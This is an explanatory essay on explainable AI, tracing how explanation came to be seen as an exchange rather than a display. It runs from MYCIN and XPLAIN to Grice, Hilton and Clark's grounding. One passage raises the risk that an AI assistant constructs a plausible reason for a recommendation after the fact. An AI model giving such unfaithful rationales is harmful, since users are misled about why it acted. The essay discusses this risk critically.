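# Explanation as a joint activity between people and AI systems, and what it means for saliency maps and feature attributions

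## The claim and the terms needed to follow it

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to help people understand why automated systems produce their outputs. This help is needed because a neural network computes its output from thousands or billions of learned numbers, none of which is a reason that a person could read. Most of the field's products are displays. A researcher writes an algorithm that takes a model and one of its outputs and returns a list of weighted inputs, a coloured picture or a paragraph of text, and the user looks at the result.

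Some psychologists and computer scientists who study how people explain things at work dispute that a display such as a saliency map is an explanation. They hold that explaining is an exchange between parties, shaped by what one of them wants to do and finds puzzling. The dispute affects how to design and test these displays, and what a bank or hospital may claim when it shows one to someone.

### One refusal and three puzzles

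Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications, and the model's output for one applicant is a refusal. The bank's software shows a bar chart next to the refusal, and everyone who opens the file sees the same chart. Each bar stands for one fact in the application, and its length shows how far that fact moved the score. A long bar towards refusal stands for debt relative to income, a shorter one in the same direction for a brief credit history, and a small bar towards approval for steady employment.

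The applicant wants to know what she can change. The length of the debt bar doesn't show how much debt she would have to pay off, or whether paying it off would be enough. The loan officer wants to know whether to override the model here. Most of the debt may be about to be written off, and the form has no box for that. The developer wants to know whether the model is broken. A sound model would produce a long debt bar for a heavily indebted applicant, but a model might also produce one if someone had entered the debt column in the wrong units.

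The case is a common example in the field. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, used a version of it to introduce an IBM toolkit of eight explanation algorithms, and chose a different algorithm for each person involved. The applicant gets a method that identifies which facts were enough for the refusal and which absent ones would have reversed it. The loan officer sees similar past applicants, and a bank executive gets a simpler model that approximates the full one. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes the toolkit's public demonstration, which has a similar set of users: a data scientist who must make sure the model works before deployment, a loan officer who makes the final decision, and a customer who wants the reason for it. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) adds that a comparison with another applicant's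 credit score might help an engineer but be of little or no value to the person refused.

IBM's remedy was to match the display better to the person, but this does not help an applicant who is still puzzled by the display meant for her. Arya and colleagues distinguish static explanations, which do not change in response to feedback, from interactive ones, which let people ask for more until they are satisfied. They note that their toolkit, like much of the literature at the time, provides static explanations.

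On the product view, the chart itself is the explanation. It is accurate or inaccurate, clear or cluttered, before anyone looks at it, and a confused applicant has failed to understand an explanation that the bank gave her. On the exchange view, the chart is a candidate explanation, meaning material that somebody offers as an explanation before anyone knows whether it helps. It may explain the refusal to a developer who has seen many such charts and notices that this debt bar is absurdly long, but it may explain nothing to the applicant until the loan officer tells her what "debt relative to income" covers and she asks whether her car loan counts.

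The product view is still common. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, complain that researchers still mostly study explanations as static things that a system produces and a user receives, even in user-centred work. They compare a bar chart of a hospital patient's readmission risk with a conversation about the same score, and argue that in conversation the unit to study is the whole sequence of turns, including interruptions and rewordings. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), which also starts from a rejected loan applicant, takes a middle position, treating explanation as both a process and a product. Because two people may take different meanings from one display, Zhong considers what an explanation algorithm extracts to be only "candidate evidence", and whether anybody understands it has to be observed separately.

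### The vocabulary

The explainer gives the explanation, the explainee is the person meant to understand it, and the explanandum is the thing to be explained. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, give the example of a phone app that tells a resident why the smart coffee machine did not make coffee. The app is the explainer, the resident is the explainee, and the machine is the explanandum, so the explainer can be separate from the system it explains. This is usually the case with AI models too, where the algorithm that draws the chart is a different program from the model that scored the loan.

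People can look at the same chart with different explananda in mind. The applicant wants to know why she was refused, while the developer wants to know how the model behaves across all applications. A local explanation is an account of why a system gave one output, and a global explanation is an account of how it works in general. The bar chart is a local explanation, which is one reason it serves the developer badly. In practice the two kinds overlap. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, call the distinction convenient but seductive, because people explaining a complex system to one another use particular cases both as illustrations of how it works in general and as hints about it.

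A feature is one of the inputs to a model, such as income or the brightness of a pixel. A feature attribution is a set of numbers that divides a model's output among its input features, and the loan chart shows one. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map over its pixels or regions. The hottest areas mark the parts of the image that counted most. LIME and SHAP, two widely used algorithms, produce feature attributions, and Arya and colleagues classify both, along with saliency maps, as static, local and feature-based. The algorithms calculate their numbers in different ways, so the numbers do not all measure the same thing.

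A one-shot explanation is shown once and is the same for every viewer, and viewers cannot question it or follow it up. The term refers only to how the explanation is presented, whatever algorithm produced it. If the bank let the applicant enter a smaller debt and watch the bars and the decision change, the explanation would no longer be one-shot, even with the same attribution method. Criticism of one-shot explanations is therefore not automatically criticism of feature attribution, though writers on both sides often confuse the two.

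A mental model is a person's working understanding of a system, which they use to predict what it will do and where it fails. For example, the loan officer might believe that the software is too harsh on the self-employed. If that is true, the officer can use the belief to decide when to override the software. An officer who doesn't realize the software is too harsh will accept its bad refusals. Researchers call accepting a system's output when it is wrong over-reliance.

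### The people who make the claim

The most persistent advocates of the exchange view are Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein, Shane Mueller and William Clancey. They work in or near cognitive systems engineering, the study of how people and machines carry out mental work together. Hoffman and Klein trained as experimental psychologists and have spent their careers on expertise. Mueller, a psychology professor at Michigan Technological University, spent five years at the research firm Klein founded (Michigan Tech, *Shane T. Mueller*). Clancey is a computer scientist whose early programs, as Clancey recalls in *Bill Clancey*, a profile on a NASA site, were meant to diagnose diseases, explain their reasoning and teach medical students. All four helped write *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), the literature review that made the claim well known. It was written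 for the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency.

Klein's side of this work is "naturalistic", meaning that it studies experienced people doing their real jobs or demanding simulations of them. Laboratory research typically gives novices a simplified task with clear goals and ample time. Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, gives the founding example. In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues interviewed and observed fire crew commanders, covering more than 30 difficult incidents and 156 decisions. The commanders made more than 80% of their decisions in under a minute. They reported comparing no options, though the researchers had expected them to compare at least two each time. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of a typical response, imagined carrying it out, and acted if it seemed likely to work. An experiment that asked volunteers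 to choose between two options could not have found this, because the task itself would have required a comparison.

The same worry applies to studies of explanation. In a laboratory study, researchers might show volunteers a loan chart and ask them to rate its clarity. In a naturalistic study, they would sit with loan officers working through real files, and might find that the officers never open the chart, or open it only when a refusal surprises them. Klein, Hoffman and Militello (2016), in *Naturalistic Decision Making + Macrocognition*, describe their community as curious about features of work that are hard to quantify and impossible to control, such as vague goals and decades of experience.

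An observer in the field often cannot tell which of many circumstances produced the result, and Klein grants that laboratory work allows theories and predictions that researchers can test quantitatively. Researchers in Klein's tradition also study experts, on the ground that novices seldom make critical decisions, but many of the people for whom banks and hospitals intend explanations are novices. Findings about a loan officer with twenty years of experience may not apply to someone applying for a loan.

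### Three readings of the claim

"Explanation is an exchange" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

On the conceptual reading, which concerns what the word "explanation" covers, nothing is an explanation until it works for someone. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) say nearly this in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*. They write that being an explanation is not a property of statements, pictures or examples, and that explaining is a process by which two parties reach common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that they know they share. Published definitions differ on what "works" requires. Of the several that Leue and colleagues collect, one requires that the information make any typical member of a target group understand, while another requires only that it contribute to the recipient's understanding. They adopt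 the weaker wording, so a loan chart that gives the applicant only partial understanding is an explanation under their definition but not under the stricter one. Their definition also refers to a representative of a group, so a bank could judge a chart in advance against a typical applicant, which restores much of the product view.

One objection to the conceptual reading is that people naturally speak of a good explanation that nobody understood. No experiment can settle how to use a word, and the reading is worth arguing over mainly because it has a practical consequence. Researchers who accept it cannot report that their system explains its outputs merely because it prints something beside them. They also have to find out whether anyone understood it.

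A harder problem is that "works for someone" can come to mean "satisfies someone". Mathur and Desai describe a traveller who asks an AI assistant why it recommended a destination. The assistant cites his earlier remarks about travelling with a child and liking the outdoors, and he is content. He cannot tell whether those remarks affected the recommendation or whether the assistant constructed the reason afterwards. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that more explanatory material may raise people's trust without improving their understanding, since people tend to overrate how well they understand complex systems. The product view is right that faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, does not depend on the audience, and its critics need this point too. If the model ignored the applicant's debt, a long debt bar is wrong however helpful she finds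 it. A defensible version of the conceptual reading must require that what the explainee comes to believe about the model is true.

On the psychological reading, understanding depends on the explainee's own activity. Hoffman and colleagues describe the simplified scheme that DARPA's programme started with: the system generates an explanation, the user receives it, the user understands it, and performance improves. They call this "spoon feeding" because it leaves out the work a person does to get from receiving an explanation to understanding it. That work is self-explanation, the explainee's own effort to make sense of a system, with or without help. The loan officer does this when looking at the debt bar, recalling a similar applicant whom the model approved, and wondering what differed.

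Unlike the conceptual reading, the psychological reading could turn out to be false. It would be undermined if people who merely looked at a display predicted the model's outputs as well as people who had to reason about it. It also implies less about design than its supporters sometimes suggest. Part of the evidence Mueller and colleagues draw on comes from students learning from examples in order to solve problems, and a student can work hard over a printed page without getting any response. A chart shown once, with a well-chosen question printed under it, might prompt all the activity the psychological reading requires.

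On the design reading, systems should support an exchange. Mueller and colleagues advise, "Build explanatory systems, not explanations," because an algorithm's first output rarely suffices without instructions, comparisons or some way to explore, and because users of a system that keeps changing need new explanations as it changes. *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021) argues that explanatory software should also answer the questions a user has but does not state, and criticises work that treats explanations only as a product, whatever the explainee's goals or knowledge. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025) goes furthest, arguing that even an interactive interface laid over a finished output is not enough, and that explainer and explainee have to build the explanation together, each responding to the other. Researchers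 call this co-construction.

The bank could act on the design reading without any new AI by printing the loan officer's telephone number under the chart. Whether this would be worth the expense is an empirical question, and it is hard to test fairly. An applicant who talks to the loan officer for ten minutes will probably learn more than one who looks at a chart for thirty seconds, but she has also had more time and more facts. To show that the conversation itself made the difference, an experimenter would have to give the other applicant the same facts and the same ten minutes.

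## Expert systems that reported their reasoning, 1975 to 1995

In the 1970s, AI researchers began building expert systems, programs that give specialist advice by applying rules taken from human experts. Users could ask many of these programs questions about their advice, which they cannot do with a one-shot explanation. The answers were often faithful, because the program printed the rules it had just applied. Users still found many of them unhelpful, and researchers developed much of what is now the exchange view while trying to work out why.

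### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, the best known of these programs, to advise doctors on treating infections. According to the 2019 review by Mueller and colleagues, they built it because doctors were prescribing broad-spectrum antibiotics without first diagnosing the infection, which might breed resistant bacteria. The doctor answered MYCIN's questions about the patient, and the program inferred which organisms were likely and recommended drugs.

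Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules. One rule was that if an organism is round and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), there is strong evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. The program worked backwards from what it needed to find out. To identify an organism, it looked up the relevant rules and tried to confirm their conditions. Each condition became a new goal, sometimes with rules of its own, and where no rule applied the program asked the doctor. It stored these goals as a tree and recorded which rules had succeeded and why the others had failed.

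*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a consultation that shows how the tree produced explanations. MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY instead of answering. The program finds the goal directly above this question in the tree, determining the organism's category, and prints the rule that connects the two. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the family that includes *E. coli*.

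A second WHY moves one level further up the tree, and MYCIN prints the rule that uses the category to identify the organism. HOW moves down the tree. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, it cites another rule and that rule's weights. When the doctor asks how it established the staining result, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

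Doctors could also type questions in English, including questions about conclusions that MYCIN had not reached. One user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus. The program found a rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and reported that the rule had failed because it required a round organism and this one was a rod. Decades later, designers of explanations for neural networks returned to the question of why a system had not reached a particular conclusion.

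### What a replay leaves out

One of MYCIN's rules, as Mueller and colleagues give it, was that if a patient has an infection and lives in the San Joaquin Valley, the infection may be fungal. If a doctor typed WHY when the program asked where the patient lived, it would have displayed this rule. The rule shows how MYCIN would use the address, but not why living in that part of California is linked to fungal infection. People who live in or visit the valley come into contact with a fungus called *Coccidioides*. MYCIN did not contain this fact because it could apply the rule without it.

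Doctors most need to know the reason for a rule when the rule fails. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey recalls that meningitis caused by *Coccidioides* once appeared in San Francisco Bay Area patients who had not been to the San Joaquin Valley, because freak winds had carried the organism to them. To make sense of such a case, a doctor has to know why the valley matters. Clancey makes the same point about a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, and a doctor who knows this can decide to break the rule when the infection might kill the child.

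When Clancey reused MYCIN's rules and explanation facility in GUIDON, a tutoring program for medical students, he was surprised at how little the explanations helped students. The rules didn't include the causes of diseases or a plan for making a diagnosis. MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in the order in which people had entered them, so it often asked about one thing before another only because the first rule had a lower number.

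Other knowledge was in the rules but impossible to recognise. For example, a rule about alcoholic patients includes the condition that the patient is over 17. This condition stops the program from asking whether a child drinks. Age is not evidence about the bacteria here, but in the printed rule the condition looks exactly like the medical conditions around it.

Clancey's remedy was NEOMYCIN, a reorganised version of MYCIN that stored the diagnostic strategy separately, as general principles such as considering common causes of a disease before unusual ones. The reorganisation took many hours of interviews with the people who had written the original rules, to recover what they had meant. In 1975 Clancey had labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but wrote much later that a more accurate label would have called them representations of what three doctors knew.

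Adding the missing knowledge raised the question of where to stop. An explanation of the tetracycline rule can go from blackened teeth to how the drug binds in bone, and then to the theory of chemical bonds. Most people are satisfied much earlier, when the explanation reaches something they already understand, such as that nobody wants black teeth. Clancey concludes that the right level of detail depends on the listener's purpose and prior knowledge.

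The most helpful explanation may be false. Medical students used to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have discredited this account, but Clancey notes that it still helps people remember the rule. By contrast, MYCIN's replays of its reasoning described the program accurately but often taught people nothing.

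### Swartout's adviser and the calcium question

William Swartout, then at MIT, found the same gap in a program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug. Digitalis is hard to administer because the toxic dose is close to the useful one and patients vary in their sensitivity. The program therefore asked about factors that make patients more sensitive, including blood calcium levels.

Mueller and colleagues quote an answer from this line of programs. A user who asks why the program asks for the calcium level learns that its goal is to begin therapy, that one step in beginning therapy is to check sensitivities, and that it is now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This answer describes the program's place in its own procedure and does not mention the heart. A doctor would want to know that high calcium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its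 natural pacemaker, and that together they can set off a dangerous irregular heartbeat. A patient with high calcium therefore needs a smaller dose of digitalis.

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, called the first kind of answer a description and the second a justification. Someone can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for, and a program can likewise follow good medical rules without representing the reasons for them. The designers worked through those reasons while writing the program but did not record them.

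Swartout's solution was to have a second program write the adviser. This program, part of the XPLAIN system, started with one store of facts about the subject, such as the effect of calcium on the heart, and another of general methods, such as checking for whatever makes a patient sensitive to a drug and adjusting the dose. It combined these into a working adviser and recorded each step. To justify something the adviser did, XPLAIN could trace the record back to the fact and method responsible.

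In the spring of 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to say their questions aloud as they used the earlier adviser, and he answered them in person. He did not formally analyze the recordings. Some users asked how the program had calculated a figure, and others asked why a recommendation made sense. The program's own questions confused some users too. When it asked whether a patient's renal function was stable, one user wondered whether "stable" could describe kidneys that were working badly but no longer getting worse.

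XPLAIN did not address this last kind of question. To answer it, a program would have to represent both what the user takes a word to mean and what the program's authors meant by it. The confused user had access to the person who could clear up the confusion in one sentence.

### What doctors asked for

Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* asked 146 physicians what an advice program would have to do to be acceptable. Earlier surveys had asked doctors only about computers in general. Of the 146, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing held at Stanford in August 1980. The other 61 were Stanford faculty and affiliated local doctors who returned a postal questionnaire, out of 149 who received one. The physicians rated 15 statements about what such programs should be able to do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

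| Rank of 15 | The program should | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| 2 | be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| 3 | display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| 7 | simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| 13 | never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| 14 | never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
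| 15 | become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

Later writers on explainable AI often cite this ranking, but it does not show that doctors would prefer a wrong answer with an explanation to a right answer without one. Both statements about accuracy required the program to *never* err, which no doctor manages, and the list included no statement that a program should usually be right. Teach and Shortliffe conclude that doctors would accept a program about as accurate as a human expert if they could interact with it properly. They also write that doctors will reject a program that gives dogmatic advice, however accurate, but a questionnaire about opinions cannot establish that.

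The sample was not typical of the profession, because the people on the course had chosen to attend it and nearly all the respondents had some connection with a university. But the ranking of demands was stable. Doctors with different backgrounds demanded almost the same things of computers, even though they differed in how they expected computers to affect medicine. The participants' demands rose after the course but stayed in the same order, although only half of them filled in the second questionnaire.

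The doctors also did not have to say what they meant by "explain", so a doctor who strongly agreed with the statement may have been imagining a colleague's reasons rather than a printed rule with a weight of 0.8. Teach and Shortliffe recommend explanations that are understandable, persuasive and adapted to what each user already knows. Aiming to persuade is risky because a program can persuade a doctor to accept bad advice.

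### The recap myth and the reactive approach

In 1988 Johanna Moore and Swartout called the assumption behind MYCIN's answers the "recap as explanation" myth, the belief that a program explains its advice by summarising the steps it took. As Mueller and colleagues put the objection, an entirely accurate summary may still be incomprehensible to the user or irrelevant to what the user wanted to know.

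Clancey and Swartout had shown that programs needed more knowledge, but a program with the right knowledge could still present it badly and have no way to recover. *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris's report on the project on which Moore and Swartout worked, describes the usual method of the time as filling in templates to produce "one-shot" explanations. Each explanation had only one form, so a program could not offer another version to a user who did not understand the first. It also could not answer follow-up questions in context, because it had no representation of how it had put its explanation together.

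*A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (Moore and Swartout, 1989) proposed giving the program such a representation. The project's test program, the Program Enhancement Advisor, suggested improvements to code written in the programming language Lisp. One suggestion was to replace the command `setq` with `setf`. Both store a value, but `setf` can store it in more kinds of place, which Lisp programmers call generalised variables. The researchers thought the more general command made code easier to maintain.

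Suppose a programmer asks why she should make this change. The system first sets a goal for the conversation, such as getting her to see how `setf` makes her code easier to maintain. It then searches its explanation strategies for one that could achieve this goal, and might choose to compare what the two commands can do. This comparison will only work if she knows what a generalised variable is, so the system assumes that she does. It writes the explanation and stores the goal, the strategy and the assumption.

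The programmer replies that she doesn't follow. A program without a record can only repeat itself or treat her reply as a new question. The reactive system can look up the goal and assumptions behind its explanation. It might then define "generalised variable", or pursue the same goal with an example instead.

The system can also use its record of the conversation to judge what an ambiguous question most likely means. If the programmer had typed only "Why?", she might have meant "why is `setf` more general?" or "why does being general make code easier to maintain?" MYCIN's designers had handled the same ambiguity more simply. MYCIN always took WHY to mean that the doctor wanted to know why a piece of information was important, and it printed this interpretation before answering.

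This design lets the user disagree on good grounds. Paris concedes that some Lisp programmers will not accept that `setf` improves maintainability, but argues that they especially need to see the reasoning because it shows them why the system made the recommendation. However, the record contains only the system's intentions and assumptions. If the programmer misunderstands the explanation and doesn't say so, the system has no information that would prompt a revision.

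### Explanation as a negotiation

The reactive system still did most of the explaining, and the user's part was to say when an explanation had gone wrong. People often play a larger part when they seek advice from another person. In 1982 Martha Pollack, Julia Hirschberg and Bonnie Webber analysed dialogues in which people called an expert for advice, and found that the callers negotiated with the expert over both what the problem was and what the answer should be.

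In MYCIN, the program decided what the problem was and which questions were relevant, while the doctor supplied facts and could ask for reasons. GUIDON gave the user a slightly larger role. Mueller and colleagues report that a student or doctor could enter a proposed drug treatment, have the program compare it with its own, and learn how the two differed.

Alison Cawsey worked on explanations too long to present all at once. The system in *Generating Interactive Explanations* (1991) planned what to cover and, separately, how to conduct the dialogue. If a user interrupted, the system dealt with the interruption and then resumed. What it presented next could depend on what had happened in the meantime, so the explanation was not settled until the conversation ended.

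In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) criticized existing explanations as little more than a trace of detailed steps, which suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than its users. They treated explaining a conclusion as a separate problem from reaching it, to be solved with its own knowledge. Their system, REX, constructed a new line of argument from the data to the conclusion, which could be more coherent than the path the expert system had taken.

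Doctors also reconstruct their reasoning when they present a diagnosis tidily after reaching it by a messy route. A program's reconstructed argument may help a doctor judge whether its diagnosis is medically sound, but it does not faithfully describe what the program computed. If the program reached the right conclusion through a faulty rule, a good reconstruction could hide the fault from the engineer who needs to find it. MYCIN's explanations did not have this problem because they replayed the rules the program had used.

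Patrick Brézillon went furthest towards what researchers now call co-construction. Mueller and colleagues count Brézillon, writing in 1994, among the first to argue that explanation in intelligent systems is cooperative problem solving. On this account, an explanation succeeds only if the system understands what the user is trying to achieve and the user understands what the system is for. This requires more of both than Moore and Swartout's approach does, and a user with a poor mental model of the system may be unable to contribute what is needed.

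### Why the work stalled and started again

By the mid-1990s, researchers had built programs that could justify their advice as well as describe it, rephrase an explanation that had failed, and resume after an interruption. Most were research prototypes that few people used for real work, and Moore and Swartout supported their approach with worked examples. The researchers had shown that a computer could hold an explanatory dialogue, but not how much more people learned from it than from a good printed explanation.

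The main obstacle was labour, because someone had to enter every fact, strategy and definition by hand. For the Program Enhancement Advisor to justify replacing one Lisp command with another, its builders had to define variables, storage locations, programs and transformations, and specify how they were related. Doing the same for medicine, a far larger subject than Lisp, would take much more work.

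Language was another obstacle. MYCIN interpreted typed questions with a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 sentence patterns, and users had to refer to things by labels such as "ORGANISM-1". Scott and colleagues call these techniques crude and say they worked because the vocabulary of infectious disease is so specific. A program like this could not follow a caller who was still working out what the problem was.

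MYCIN never went into routine use. Several researchers blamed the failure of early expert systems on explanations that expert users could not understand, but Mueller and colleagues also list practical reasons for MYCIN's. Hospitals had no patient databases, so doctors had to type everything in. There were no terminals in the clinics or on the wards, and a consultation took 20 minutes. These problems would have kept MYCIN out of routine use even if its explanations had been perfect, so its failure is weak evidence that doctors rejected it for explaining badly.

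Developers did use explanations. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, judged that edited traces of a program's reasoning helped people debug it but had limited value for most users. Nunes and Jannach reviewed 217 studies in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations* and agree that non-experts often found the early chains of rules hard to understand, and that in many cases people used them only for debugging.

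Tutoring programs did better with learners. Mueller and colleagues describe a 1995 test of SHERLOCK, which taught technicians to find faults in electronic circuits. Apprentices with three years' experience who trained on it for about 25 hours outperformed technicians with ten or more. But the researcher who ran the test attributed the gain to realistic practice, so it is unclear how much the program's explanations contributed.

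Expert systems then went out of fashion, and research on explaining them declined. Mueller and colleagues call the roughly two decades from the early 1990s an "Explainability Winter", although some work on explanation continued for tutoring programs and for systems that reason with probabilities or past cases. Interest returned in the 2010s with neural networks, because developers often did not understand how these networks worked.

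MYCIN's replays were easy to produce because its rules came from experts, so a program could translate them back into words that a doctor would recognise. The new neural networks contained no such rules, and researchers had to find ways of getting any readable account out of them at all. MYCIN's developers had also considered any readable explanation an advance, so they did not at first regard the missing justifications as a defect.

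Researchers also produced much of the new work for other researchers, who could interpret a technical display without help. Heat maps suited them well because they could compute one for any image without a hand-built model of the subject, a dictionary or a record of what the viewer wanted to know.

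## Theories of explanation as conversation, 1975 to 2001

While computer scientists were building expert systems, philosophers and psychologists were studying what makes a good answer to "why?". Some analysed the logic of the question, and others recorded people talking to a partner or a tutor. Most of the theory behind the exchange view comes from this work. The most serious rival view, which dates from the same period, is that an explanation is good because it states the real causes, whoever is listening.

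### What a why-question leaves unsaid

The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that a why-question has three parts. The topic is the fact that the asker wants explained. The contrast class is the set of things that might have happened, including the topic. The relevance relation determines what kind of reason counts as an answer, such as a cause or a purpose. The asker usually states only the topic, and the listener has to work out the rest from context.

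An explanation can be true but useless to someone if it addresses a different contrast from the one they have in mind. Suppose the smoke alarm in a kitchen goes off and a woman asks why. If she means "why today, when it was silent yesterday?", the answer is that someone burned the toast. If she means "why the kitchen alarm and not the one in the hall?", the answer is that the kitchen door was shut. If she is surprised that the alarm works at all, the answer is that her brother changed the battery on Sunday.

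Van Fraassen represented a why-question as a triple, ⟨P, X, R⟩, for topic, contrast class and relevance relation. An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It claims that P is true, that the other members of X are false, that A is true, and that A bears the relation R to P and X. If P is false or another member of X is true, a listener can reject the question instead of answering it. For example, if both alarms went off, nothing explains why only the kitchen one did. Similarly, a refused applicant might ask why the bank's model approved her neighbour and not her, when it had refused them both. A loan officer could tell her that her neighbour was also refused, which a bar chart of feature attributions would not show.

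The relevance relation can change while the topic and the contrast stay the same. If asked why blood circulates, one person will say that the heart pumps it, and another will say that it has to carry oxygen to the tissues. When a doctor asked Swartout's digitalis adviser about calcium, the program gave a reason that had the wrong relevance relation to the question.

Anyone who prepares an explanation in advance has to guess which contrast the audience has in mind. Feature attribution methods generally build in a contrast through their baseline, the reference input against which they measure each feature's effect. If the viewer is thinking of a different alternative, they will get a faithful chart for the wrong question, and they may see no sign of the mismatch.

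### Telling people what they do not already know

Even with the contrast fixed, an event can have many causes, and a speaker has to choose among them. The philosopher Paul Grice described the conventions behind such choices in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice thought that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate, and summed up the expectation in four maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
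- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or have no evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Speakers often break these maxims, and Grice was interested in what listeners infer when they assume the speaker is still cooperating. In one of his examples, a teacher recommends a student for a philosophy job by praising only his English and his attendance. The reader concludes that the student is bad at philosophy, though the teacher never says so.

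The psychologist Denis Hilton combined Grice's maxims with the idea of contrast. *A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) argues that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". People compare the case in which the event happened with one in which it did not. They call a factor that differs between the two "the" cause and treat whatever the cases share as background. Hilton's example is why the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Japan in 1945. If the alternative is defeating Japan by conventional means, the usual justification is that the bomb saved hundreds of thousands of lives. If the alternative is bombing North Korea in 1951, the answer might be that in 1945 the United States did not fear nuclear retaliation from its enemy's allies. The bombing also required the United States and Japan to be at war, but they would have been at war without it, so citing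 the war does not explain why the bomb was dropped.

The maxims narrow the choice further. A cause the asker already knows about is uninformative, however large its effect, so a good causal explanation fills the gap in the asker's knowledge. "Someone burned the toast" informs the woman upstairs, but not the person who burned it. Likewise, an applicant who knows she is heavily in debt may learn little from a long debt bar.

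Hilton also distinguishes explaining an event from describing someone's general character. Suppose Paul helps Linda today. Almost everyone helps Linda, and Paul helps almost everyone, but he has hardly ever helped Linda before. People asked to explain today's help mostly attribute it to the occasion, but they would probably still call Paul a helpful person because he helps most people. Similarly, an accurate global explanation of how a model generally behaves can be a poor local explanation of why it refused a particular applicant.

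Experiments on these judgements also showed that people's explanations depend on the answer format. When a form listed only single causes, and people had to write in any combination themselves, combinations made up 35% to 37% of answers. In two studies that listed every combination, they made up 48% and 61%. The loan chart has a similar restriction, with a bar for debt and a bar for credit history but none for the two together.

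Listeners learn from a speaker's choice of cause as well as from the cause itself. In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg give the example of Suzy, who must pass tests in anatomy and physiology to enter medical school. She knows one subject well and the other badly, and her flatmate has forgotten which. When Suzy says she got in because she passed anatomy, the flatmate can guess that anatomy was her weak subject, because people tend to cite the more surprising of two causes when an outcome needs both. When either cause would have been enough, they tend to cite the more ordinary one.

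Kirfel and colleagues tested whether listeners can use these habits of explanation to infer things the speaker hasn't said. In the first experiment, people knew whether the outcome needed both causes or only one, and they inferred from the explanation how normal the cited cause was. In the second, people knew how normal the cited cause was, and they inferred whether the outcome needed both causes. The pattern held for events that were statistically rare and for events that broke a rule.

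These inferences are reliable only if the explainer chooses causes as people do. An algorithm that ranks features by their effect on the score will put debt first even if the applicant's debt is typical. She may read the chart as she would a remark from the loan officer and wrongly conclude that her debt is unusual, even though the numbers are faithful to the model. However, Kirfel and colleagues studied sentences spoken by people, and viewers may not treat a ranked chart as a remark.

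### Checking that the other person has understood

Grice and Hilton describe what a considerate speaker would say. Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford, thought that speakers could not manage this alone, because they can't know in advance how a listener will understand their words. *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) argues that people who act together rely on a vast amount of common ground and have to update it moment by moment, a process Clark called grounding.

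Grounding begins when one person presents something, such as a remark or a description. The other accepts it with an "uh-huh" or a fitting next remark, or signals trouble by frowning, hesitating or asking a question. If there is trouble, the two repair the presentation by rewording it, adding to it or replacing it until both accept it. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, call the whole unit a contribution, which is complete when both people believe that the listener has understood "well enough for current purposes". This standard depends on the purpose, so two people chatting about a film can stop much sooner than two people discussing a drug dose.

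Clark and Brennan discuss a recorded conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and he says "yeah" before she answers no. Clark and Brennan argue that when Barbara queried the question, Alan had uttered it but had not yet succeeded in asking it. If explaining works the same way, a bank that displays a chart has presented something but has not yet explained it.

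Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) observed the process with tangrams, which are silhouettes made of geometric pieces that people find hard to describe. A "director" told a "matcher", who could not see the director's cards, how to put a set of them in order. Matchers accepted only 18% of first descriptions without further discussion. A director might begin by describing a figure as someone ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and after several rounds say only "the ice skater".

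In face-to-face work, repair can begin before the speaker has finished the sentence. Clark and Krych (2004) had directors tell builders how to assemble Lego models. Directors who could see the builder's hands often changed an instruction partway through when they saw where a block was going. Builders who worked from recorded instructions made many more errors.

### Listeners who heard everything and could not respond

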